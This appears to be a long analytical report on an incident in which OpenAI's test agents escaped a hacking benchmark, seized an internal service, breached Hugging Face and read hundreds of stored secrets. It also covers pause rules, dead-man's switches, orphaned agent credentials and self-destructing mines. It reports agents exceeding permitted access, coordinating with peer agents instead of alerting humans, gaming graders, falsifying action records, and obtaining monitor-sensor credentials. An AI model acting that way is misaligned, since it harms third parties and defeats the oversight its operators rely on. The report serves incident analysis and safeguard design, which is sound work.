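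Late on July 4, the agents overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, and the service went down. Responders investigated the next day and found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw they knew about and switched to a rebuilt version. Testing resumed on July 7. The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and by 00:06 the next day an agent had reached the internet again.

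The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11. They continued until July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access. On July 16 Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on July 19, about unusual activity involving internal accounts. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible for it.

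| Signal | What OpenAI did | Time from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees forbidden activity | Let training and testing continue | About 46 days before |
| June 27: security alert | Investigated and let the run continue | 14 days before |
| July 5: alert after the outage | Repaired the service and resumed tests two days later | 6 days before |
| July 16: Hugging Face announces the incident | Asked about its own data | 5 days after |
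| July 19: security alert | Began stopping runs five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the break-in began and disclosed it publicly three days later. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. It began stopping the test 22 days after the June alert and understood what had happened about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

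### Alerts without consequences

OpenAI's responders read the June alert and correctly identified its source, whereas Knight Capital's staff generally left their warning emails unread. Better detection alone would therefore not have changed the result at OpenAI. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since the agent was supposed to attempt hacking.

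A rule written before the test could have removed the need for that judgment. For example, OpenAI could have listed the machines each agent was allowed to attack and had the system stop any run that accessed any other machine. The on-call staff would then have had to justify restarting a run rather than interrupting it.

The response on July 5 was much more serious, but it focused on the damaged service. OpenAI closed one route, then launched new agents on the same kind of tasks, and they found another route within hours. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' unauthorised contact or understand its significance. The team that saw the contact in May and the responders who investigated in June each had part of the explanation. OpenAI could have brought these parts together by allowing no new runs until someone had explained why the agents attacked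 the service.

OpenAI judged its own response slightly differently in two documents published the same day. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

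Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20, and staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. They then found another version of the model, which they shut down on July 29. As with the laboratory agents' background scripts, staff could stop only what they knew was running. OpenAI has since been developing a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

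Much of the attack had ended before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an unexpected external process probably killed them, but could not identify the process.

### Too many transcripts for people to read

METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At that length, reading all 1,300 would take about 65 years of full-time work, and these transcripts covered only the agents that METR had reason to examine.

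Reviewing a random sample, which would have exposed Michigan's software within weeks, works less well here. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 that cooperated were 4 percent of them. A sample of 100 transcripts would then have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one cooperating agent, but reading the sample would have taken 10,000 hours. A weekly review would also have been too slow, because on July 11 the share of cooperating agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours.

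METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it deliberately gave misleading answers. An automatic monitor can read far more than a person can, but someone still has to check a sample of its judgments against the original records.

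### Agents that did not call a human

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of these reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part. But METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

That is less than half a percent of the transcripts. The figure covers only agents that had come into contact with the cooperating group, and it is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts. The agents' written reasoning shows that some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it because a test run has no user to write to. A few took their concerns to the other agents instead and treated the group as an authority.

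A reporting tool could remove the second obstacle. The deployer would give every agent a command that messages the security team, and the instructions would say that using it never lowers the agent's score. Even a very low reporting rate could help in a large batch, since one early report might be enough. If three agents in 1,300 had used such a tool before July 11, OpenAI would have had three more warnings.

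But copies of one model tend to reason alike, so a deployer cannot assume that at least one of a thousand agents will object. The warnings would also have gone to an organisation that had already let a test continue after an alert. In an unwatched deployment, nobody reads the messages, so a report of a break-in should automatically pause the run.

### A permitted way to give up

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the cooperating agents discussed. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. That is more than 22 percent, so the models may have passed some of these tasks by cheating, or the estimate may be too high.

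An agent with an impossible task could keep trying or fail. Its instructions ruled out using any flaw except the assigned one, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. Some agents were also allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get. Agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to join the group.

The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to do something forbidden, and a large batch multiplies those chances. If 22 percent of 30,000 agents have impossible tasks, and each of those agents has a 1 percent chance per hour of trying something forbidden, about 500 will do so in the first eight hours. A time limit reduces that number, but a batch this large also needs a way for agents to stop well before the limit.

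OpenAI says agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. It is expanding its use of graders, the programs that score an agent's work, to reward this behavior in training. Without such a reward, an agent has little reason to stop. If a solved task earns one point and stopping earns none, even a 1 percent chance of cheating successfully gives a higher expected score than honestly admitting failure.

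Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a task and 0.3 points for stopping. Stopping is then better than any cheat with less than a 30 percent chance of success, but it is also better than honest work on a difficult task that the agent has a 20 percent chance of solving. The grader can reduce this problem by giving the 0.3 points only if the task is impossible. If the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is, it would expect 0.15 points from stopping and 0.2 from continuing, so it would keep working. To train agents this way, the developer needs some tasks that it knows are impossible, which it can create by breaking solvable ones.

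OpenAI had sometimes created impossible tasks by accident and rewarded the wrong response. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular timestamp, but the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received a reward.

When an agent can't finish its task in an unwatched run, it should record why and end the run, because nobody will answer a request for clarification. The system should then remove the agent's access. The accounting agent that Mandiant described also needed a way to stop like this when it found a record it could not repair.

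Permission to give up would not have stopped every agent. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. The agents kept going because they believed the grader would reject answers obtained this way, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader. But OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

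### A pause when responders are unsure

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour. The monitors read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It had switched off the filters to avoid limiting what the models could do, but it could still have included a monitor, because one that only reads does not limit them.

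When a monitor flags worrying activity, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before this rule, the agents kept running when responders were unsure.

The rule could have changed the outcome in June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real and would have had to pause the run two weeks before the break-in. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. Both results depend on how staff interpret "false positive", since a responder who thinks hacking is normal in a hacking test might still dismiss a real alert.

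Pausing when in doubt makes sense if the interruption would do much less harm than a possible intrusion. If a pause costs $20,000 in delays and an intrusion costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 0.4 percent. But if nearly every alert turns out to be harmless, responders may tire and start closing alerts after a quick look.

### Stopping when nobody answers

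The pause rule works only if someone responds. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a system to terminate a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

This is a dead-man's switch. When the monitor raises a severe alert, the system pages the responders and starts a timer. If someone answers before the timer runs out, they decide what happens next; otherwise, the system ends the test. Without the switch, an alert at five on a Sunday morning has no effect until a responder wakes up.

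The switch is meant for cases where nobody responds, so it would not have stopped the run in June, when the staff answered and chose to continue. The pause rule covers responders who hesitate. The switch also depends on the monitor, because its timer starts only after an alert, but spacecraft timers start whenever contact is lost, even if nothing else seems wrong.

A deployer building such a switch would have to decide which response cancels the timer. If tapping "acknowledge" on a phone is enough, a responder can tap it and fall asleep again. A safer timer would restart after an acknowledgement and stop only when a named person ends the run or records a reason for letting it continue.

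The switch must also work if the agents disable the monitor. The July 19 agents had obtained credentials for some of the monitoring tool's sensors, although OpenAI does not report that they used them to disable anything. The monitor could send the switch a signal every minute, and the switch could end the run if several signals in a row failed to arrive. The agents must have no access to the switch or to the key that authenticates the signals.

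In a deployment with no responders, every severe alert would end the run. This is a small loss for a test, which the company can restart. An agent that controls something people depend on would need a safe state to fall back to, because an abrupt stop could cause harm. OpenAI says its long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the wait for a responder to answer.

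### A monitor tested in hindsight

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time for a 30-minute decision. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents often described their plans in their chains of thought.

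OpenAI tested its current monitor on a case whose answer it already knew. During its investigation, the company had adjusted a monitor to catch more behaviour like that seen in the incident. If the current monitor includes those adjustments, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. A better test would use incidents that the developers had not seen when they built the monitor.

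OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for this test. The rate matters because a monitor that paged staff about every run would also have caught the attack. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of 30,000 runs, staff would receive 300 false alarms. Investigating them at 30 minutes each would take 150 hours, and a real alert could easily wait in the queue.

A page "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face may also have been too late for another victim. About 44 hours before that breach, the agents broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. A page 30 hours before the breach, for example, would fit OpenAI's claim but would have come after the break-in at Modal's customer.

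The records a monitor reads may not be reliable either. METR found that agents, in small experiments, had created false records of actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. A monitor would still have had something to detect, because the agents' preparations remained visible and METR found no evidence that the agents tried to falsify their chains of thought.

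OpenAI's customers also have an automatic reviewer that examines individual actions, and the company says this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. In another experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would leave seven, which might still be too many, because one agent's discovery in July was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

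### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three researchers spent six days at its offices. The company limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked, its own investigation or its planned remedies. Almost every transcript the researchers read dated from July 7 or later.

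The account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR did not investigate why the on-call staff let the June run continue or who knew about the sighting in May. Hugging Face's announcement independently supports the later dates, but only OpenAI can document what its staff knew before July 7. OpenAI had some reason to play down its failures, though the record it published still reflects poorly on it.

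Fortune (2026) criticised OpenAI for denying the investigators access to the model mainly responsible, and for failing to preserve about 10 percent of the agents' logs. It cited Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune called for a regulator that could compel companies to cooperate.

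According to METR, OpenAI told the researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own staff could not use it either. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented experiments that might have shown how often the model behaved this way. METR estimated that its data covered a little over 90 percent of the cooperating agents' communications. It attributed the gap partly to resets of the agents' virtual computers, which erased recent records, and to transcripts that ended early. Neither cause suggests deliberate deletion, but a company that runs unwatched agents should store their logs where a reset cannot erase them.

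OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted a redaction. It took no payment beyond the free computing credits. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The prompt's wording would help outsiders judge whether the agents had any permission to stop.

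### Old logs and later discoveries

Similar incidents happened at other companies and in other months. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported a similar episode from earlier in the year that OpenAI had kept quiet about for weeks.

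OpenAI then began to publish incidents under a new disclosure framework. The first reports covered six more cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four others, which involved financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

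A stored log can go unread for months. In June, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical bushfire data. OpenAI discovered this on September 29, 13 to 17 weeks later, and told the state government after a 48-hour review. These details come from the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026). The website was the sixth Australian government site whose operators OpenAI had notified since September.

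The review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. Monitoring the agents as they worked would also have been expensive, but it could have stopped some of the intrusions, whereas the review can only find them afterwards.

The review was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records. A deployer that cannot read its logs now should still keep them long enough to investigate a complaint that arrives months later.

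## Forgotten agents that keep their access to company systems

OpenAI could name the people in charge of its test runs, but companies also have agents with nobody in charge because the employee who built them has left or changed jobs. An orphaned agent may sit idle for years or keep working. Either way, it keeps its access to email, customer records or payments until someone revokes it.

Surveys suggest that few companies have a process for preventing forgotten agents from keeping their access, but firms that sell remedies paid for or produced much of the evidence. Public reports do not appear to include a well-documented case of harm caused by a forgotten AI agent. The closest thorough account, from June 2026, involves a credential left over from an abandoned software project.

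### How an agent loses its owner

Suppose a sales employee builds an agent that updates customer records every night. The agent needs credentials to prove that it may use other systems. One kind is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request and that usually works for anyone who has a copy. Another is an OAuth token, which lets a program into someone's account without giving it their password. The agent may also have a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person and has its own permissions.

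When an employee responsible for an AI agent leaves, the company closes the employee's account but can miss the agent's credentials, according to Obsidian Security, which sells protection for business software. The agent then keeps running, and nobody receives its alerts. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine identities, says this happens because an agent's permissions don't depend on anyone's employment. Nobody takes over the agent unless the company has decided in advance who will.

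Whether an agent keeps its access after its builder leaves depends on whose identity it uses. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports, from a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, that 31 percent of organisations let agents act under a human user's identity. Closing that person's account should also end the agent's access, which serves as a crude expiry. But the agent has all of the person's permissions, and its actions look like theirs in the logs.

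Another 43 percent used shared service accounts, and some organisations used both methods. An agent on a shared account is the hardest to retire, because closing the account would also stop every other program that uses it. In the survey, 36 percent gave agents their own accounts. Such an agent also remains after its builder leaves, but the company can remove it without affecting other programs.

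### What the surveys asked and who paid

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good practice in computer security, ran Baron's survey and one other online in January 2026. In each case, a company that sells identity software for agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Token Security paid for the larger survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which had 418 responses and is the source of a widely repeated figure of 82 percent. Simko (2026) gives the fuller wording in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article on Token Security's website: 82 percent of respondents had discovered at least one "AI agent or autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. An ordinary script that moves files at night might count as an autonomous workflow.

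The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) states in its press release that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents. This overstates the survey answers, because respondents reported agents they had discovered over the past year, which were therefore no longer unknown. Many of these agents may also have had an active owner who had never told the security team.

Only 21 percent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and only 19 percent were highly confident that they fully retired agents they no longer needed. A small company might retire agents properly without a formal process, but its staff would then presumably have been more confident. In an earlier Alliance survey, which Oasis Security paid for, 78 percent of organisations had no documented, formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, according to Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity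 and AI Security Report Released*.

If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the 82 percent would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. But the Alliance gives no response rate and describes them only as professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations. Another of its surveys suggests that the real uncertainty is much larger. In the Token Security survey, 65 percent of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity and published five days earlier, reported 47 percent.

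In Baron's survey, which the company Aembit paid for, 28 percent of respondents, the largest group, said their security team is mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can reach. Another 21 percent named developers, 19 percent named IT, and 9 percent reported no clear owner. The 9 percent is not an estimate of how many agents are orphans, because the question was about departments. A company could put its security team in charge of agents' access and still have 200 agents whose purpose nobody remembers.

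A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their organisations replaced agents' credentials, and another 9 percent said their organisations rarely or never did. Some of the other results need careful interpretation. The headline of Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is based on the 68 percent who did not choose "very clearly", some of whom might have said "fairly clearly". Also, 18 percent said their organisation used no agents, but only 15 percent said it had none in production, when the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

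The surveys' sponsors benefit from alarming results. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many companies have no routine for retiring agents, but they can't show how many orphaned agents exist or how much harm those agents do.

### Idle agents and agents that still act

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44 percent had not run for 180 days. The 180-day figure is a better guide to abandonment, since an agent that prepares quarterly accounts is idle for about 90 days between runs. These counts also come from a seller, but they are more useful than opinions because they are drawn from companies' own systems.

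An idle agent does nothing until someone starts it or steals its credentials. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without checking who sent the request. If "dormant" means idle for 60 days, that is about 19 percent of all agents that were switched on. An outsider who starts one can make it use whatever access it still has.

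Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* has a similar figure for chatbots that employees have connected to company data, such as a customised version of ChatGPT that can read sales records. Nobody had ever used 65.4 percent of them, but their access was still active. Token Security drew this figure from its own customers and does not give the number of chatbots or companies. The figure would also include a chatbot that someone made last week and hasn't tried yet.

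These chatbots act only when a person writes to them, so an unused one does no work unwatched, but the wrong person could find it. Of the connected chatbots, 28.8 percent were open to everyone in the organisation, and 41 percent of those with outside tools could change data as well as read it. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compared these chatbots to forgotten keys and service accounts, and said that companies treat agents as disposable experiments.

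Orphaned agents that still act are a different problem, because their mistakes accumulate every day even without an attacker. They are also harder to find, because a recent run makes an agent look useful even if nobody wants its work any more. In Arrakis's data, about 24 percent of the agents had run in the past 60 days.

The best-known stories about forgotten agents are fictional. One by Engle, a co-founder of the identity company 1Kosmos, begins with "Imagine this" and describes a purchasing agent that orders 500 laptops for $340,000 three months after its builder has left.

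### OpenClaw agents exposed to the internet

Individuals leave agents exposed as well. OpenClaw's control page is meant to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the whole internet, by mistake or for convenience.

Estimates of how many copies of OpenClaw are exposed online vary widely. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 on January 31, 2026 (*OpenClaw in the Wild*, 2026). Twelve days later, Constantinescu (2026) reported a much higher count from another company, SecurityScorecard, in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. At the end of March, Censys confirmed 63,070, according to longform.social (2026), while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites checks from about the same time that found roughly 500,000.

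The eightfold gap in March is too large to come from growth, so the counts must measure different things. Censys's January search, for example, looked for control pages with either of two earlier product names in the title. A machine can also drop out of a count if its owner closes the port (numbered channel) on which OpenClaw listens, even if other services on the machine remain open.

The scans don't show which agents their owners have forgotten, since many exposed agents may be in daily use. The number that strangers could take over is more useful, and ASTELD puts it at more than 15,000, or about 3 percent of its total. If the owners have lost interest in these agents, nobody will install the updates that would fix them.

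### An abandoned credential at Klue

Klue, which sells information about companies' competitors, once created a credential to test a connection to another company's product. It dropped the project but left the credential working. In June 2026 an attacker apparently used it to break in, according to Huntress (2026), a security company that was a Klue customer. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a warning from the body that oversees US brokerages, notes that the credential belonged to a service account.

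On June 11 the attacker changed Klue's code to collect the OAuth tokens that linked Klue to its customers' accounts on other services, including those holding their sales records. Klue noticed strange behaviour the next day, cancelled the tokens and sent customers a general warning on June 13. On June 16 the attacker emailed Huntress staff and gave them 48 hours to make contact. Huntress's data, mostly business contacts, prices and sales notes, appeared online on June 22. FINRA counted more than a dozen affected organisations.

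Klue noticed the break-in after about a day, but the unused credential had been open to misuse since the project ended. Huntress calls it "long-disused" and gives no date. An expiry date would have disabled the credential without anyone at Klue having to remember the project.

An earlier case did involve an AI agent's credentials. In June 2025 the company Context released a workspace whose agents could act in a user's other accounts. At least one employee of Vercel, a web-hosting company, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All". According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker broke into Context's systems in March 2026, probably stole users' tokens, and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The attacker then reached Vercel's internal systems and began going through customers' stored settings, which Trend Micro (2026) lists as confirmed.

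Context stopped the original break-in that month, but did not realise until Vercel supplied information in April that the attacker had probably taken tokens. Context does not say whether the employee still used the agents. If so, the agents were not orphans, and the employee would probably have renewed their access. Context had shut down the product's servers, but shutting down an agent's servers does not by itself cancel the tokens that other companies have issued to it.

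Concern about orphaned AI agents is based on surveys and on older experience with service accounts and keys. That experience is relevant because an agent's key works like any other program's, and a thief who finds the key can use it without the agent.

### Access that lapses unless someone renews it

If an agent's credentials expire, it loses access by default, even when everyone has forgotten about it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* recommends that credentials expire when a task is complete and be renewed only if they are still needed.

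Some systems rotate keys, regularly replacing an old one with a new one. A fifth of Baron's respondents said their agents' credentials changed continuously or with every use. Rotation soon makes a stolen copy useless, but unlike expiry, it doesn't end a forgotten agent's access, because the agent receives each new key automatically.

A named employee who is responsible for the agent's work should renew its access, with a second person as a substitute. When the company closes the first person's account, the system can pass the agent to the substitute and shorten its remaining access to seven days. If the substitute doesn't accept the agent, the agent loses its access. Assigning an agent to a team's shared mailbox works poorly because everyone may assume someone else has read the reminder.

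The right length for an access term depends on how much damage the agent could do, and the formula for the best interval between reviews also applies to renewals. Suppose a renewal costs $5 in staff time, an agent loses its owner about once in 720 days, and an orphaned agent costs an average of $2 a day in waste and risk. The best term is then √(2 × 5 × 720 / 2), or 60 days. For an agent that could do four times as much damage, at $8 a day, the best term is 30 days.

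On an agent's end date, the system should refuse to start new runs but let the current one finish, up to a limit of perhaps an hour, and then cancel the agent's credentials. It can keep the settings for a few months in case a new owner wants to restore the agent.

To retire an agent fully, the company also has to switch off its schedules and webhooks, cancel its credentials with every service that issued them, and hand over or delete the data it has stored.

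### A permanent key and a 30-day key

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and 100 of them lose their owners each year. If keys are permanent and the company has no process for retiring agents, 300 orphaned agents will have working keys after three years. If keys expire after 30 days and only an owner can renew them, a key lasts an average of 15 days after its owner leaves, so about four orphaned agents have working keys at any time.

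Suppose also that attackers find and use one in 500 orphaned keys a year. Over the three years, the permanent keys add up to 450 years of exposure, because an average of 150 are live at any time. The 30-day keys add up to about 12 years.

| | Permanent keys | 30-day keys |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned agents with working keys after three years | 300 | About 4 |
| Expected break-ins over three years | 0.9 | 0.025 |
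| Loss from one orphaned agent that wastes $100 a day | $36,500 a year | $3,000 at most |

Making keys expire sooner reduces the number that a thief can use, but it does little to limit the damage from a key that still works. Klue's attacker needed about a day, and a thief who steals a 30-day key just after its renewal has a month, which may be used to create other ways in.

### Careless renewals and accidental lapses

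An owner who is asked every month to renew an agent's access may soon approve it without thinking. The requirement still handles the usual case, in which the owner has left the company and can't approve the renewal. It works less well when a manager inherits 40 agents and approves them all at once, or when the owner is still at the company but has stopped reading the agent's output.

The system can make it harder to renew an agent's access carelessly if it refuses bulk approvals and shows the owner one recent result before accepting a renewal. The owner then checks at least a little of the agent's work each month.

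A company could automatically cancel any agent's credential that has gone unused for 180 days, without asking the agent's owner to decide. On Arrakis's figures, this would cut off 44 percent of agents. It would also cut off an agent that runs once a year, so the owner needs a warning and an easy way to restore access. The rule never catches an orphaned agent that is still active, because every run resets the count, so a person needs to renew that agent's access.

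The more serious objection to expiring keys is that some will lapse by accident. A thousand agents with 30-day keys need about 12,000 renewals a year. If owners miss 1 percent, 120 keys will lapse on agents that people still need, compared with 100 on orphaned agents. Most lapses would then be mistakes, and staff might start asking for permanent keys again. With 90-day keys, accidental lapses fall to about 40 a year, but about 12 orphaned agents have working keys at any time instead of four.

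A substitute owner reduces the mistakes without lengthening the term. If the substitute catches nine in ten of the renewals the owner misses, the 120 lapses fall to 12. For an agent that pays wages or answers patients, even one lapse may be too many. The company can either switch such an agent to read-only access on the end date while the system keeps calling people, or have staff ready to do the work by hand.

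### Agents that can renew their own access

The rule against agents renewing their own processes also applies to credentials, but OAuth often lets a program extend its own access by design. The program receives a token that lasts perhaps an hour and a refresh token, which it can exchange for another short-lived token without asking anyone. Access can continue for as long as the refresh token works, so the end date has to apply to the refresh token too.

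Arrakis found agents with administrative privileges in some of its customers' systems. Such an agent may be able to create a second key before its first one expires. An agent told to keep a nightly job running could treat an expired key as a fault to repair, even if it has no wish to survive. To prevent this, the company has to deny the agent permission to create or extend credentials.

An agent that works under its owner's identity is harder to restrict, because it could renew its own access. The renewal page should require something the agent can't supply, such as a physical security key that the owner has to touch.

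## Mines and spacecraft: machines built to act when contact is lost

A credential that lapses unless someone renews it is a recent use of an old idea. Long before AI agents, engineers had to plan for machines that their operators might not return to or be able to reach. Armies lay mines and move on, and spacecraft lose contact with Earth. Both machines have long records of how automatic safeguards work in practice, but their designers chose opposite defaults. A modern scattered mine destroys itself when its time runs out, whereas a spacecraft that receives no commands tries to repair its radio link and may then keep working for years.

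### One hour, 30 days and 120 days

The earliest rule is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes. It forbids unanchored contact mines, which float freely and explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines have no time limit, but they must become harmless if they break loose. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since, and it does not cover newer mines that detect ships without contact. It did influence customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

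*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 0.1 percent may still work as mines after 120 days.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need the same features unless the minefield is fenced, guarded and marked, according to a Polish explanatory note in the legal database INFORLEX. An army can therefore either watch its minefield or use self-limiting mines. The same choice would suit AI agents. A deployer would either assign someone to check the results or accept a short lifetime for the agent.

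### Why a mine needs two ways to stop

The first mechanism is a timer that detonates the mine. The second, called self-deactivation, relies on the battery running down, since the mine cannot fire without power. In American mines this happens within 90 to 120 days, even if the timer's circuit has failed.

If the two mechanisms fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate failure rates. A timer that fails 10 percent of the time and a battery mechanism that fails 1 percent of the time together leave one mine in a thousand still working. A single mechanism would have to be 99.9 percent reliable to do as well, and showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, it takes 29 such trials to show that the timer is 90 percent reliable and about 300 to show that the battery mechanism is 99 percent reliable.

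The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both mechanisms. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 timers fail, and in 100 of those mines the same defect keeps the battery from running down. Those 100 mines still work after 120 days, along with about 9 of the other 900. The total is about 109, more than ten times what the treaty allows.

An AI agent's closest equivalent to the battery is a prepaid balance that runs out. A scheduler must send a command to stop an agent on its end date, but an empty balance stops paid work without one. The deployer should keep the scheduler and the balance on separate systems, so that one broken server or stolen administrator password can't disable both.

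### Duds in Kuwait

The best field evidence comes from GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors on the 1991 Gulf War. American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense put the self-destruct mechanism's reliability at 99.99 percent, and its tests of almost 67,000 mines had left no live ones. At that rate, the war should have produced about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing just one of the seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported 1,977 of them.

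The contractor's count includes 746 anti-tank mines of one type, but American forces reported firing only 432 of that type. The contractor may have misidentified some, or the forces may have used more than they recorded. The result does not depend on these mines, though. Nearly all the mines used were air-dropped Gators, and the contractor found 1,046 Gator duds in one sector alone. That is 0.9 percent of the 116,770 Gators that American forces reported dropping, or about 90 times the official failure rate.

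The Department of Defense replied that the draft report contained factual inaccuracies and relied on "assertions and speculations" but, according to GAO, offered no alternative figures. The Army's 1998 field manual said that 2 to 5 percent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct, at least 200 times the official failure rate of 0.01 percent. Even 5 percent would meet the 1996 treaty's limit for the first 30 days. An army that trusted the official rate instead of planning around the treaty's more cautious figure would have sent soldiers into areas it wrongly thought were clear.

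Some dud mines cannot explode. In one test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could explode. But a mine with a dead battery still contains explosive. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that more than a year after the war, they had seen what they thought were Gator duds explode with no apparent trigger. They suspected that the desert heat had set them off.

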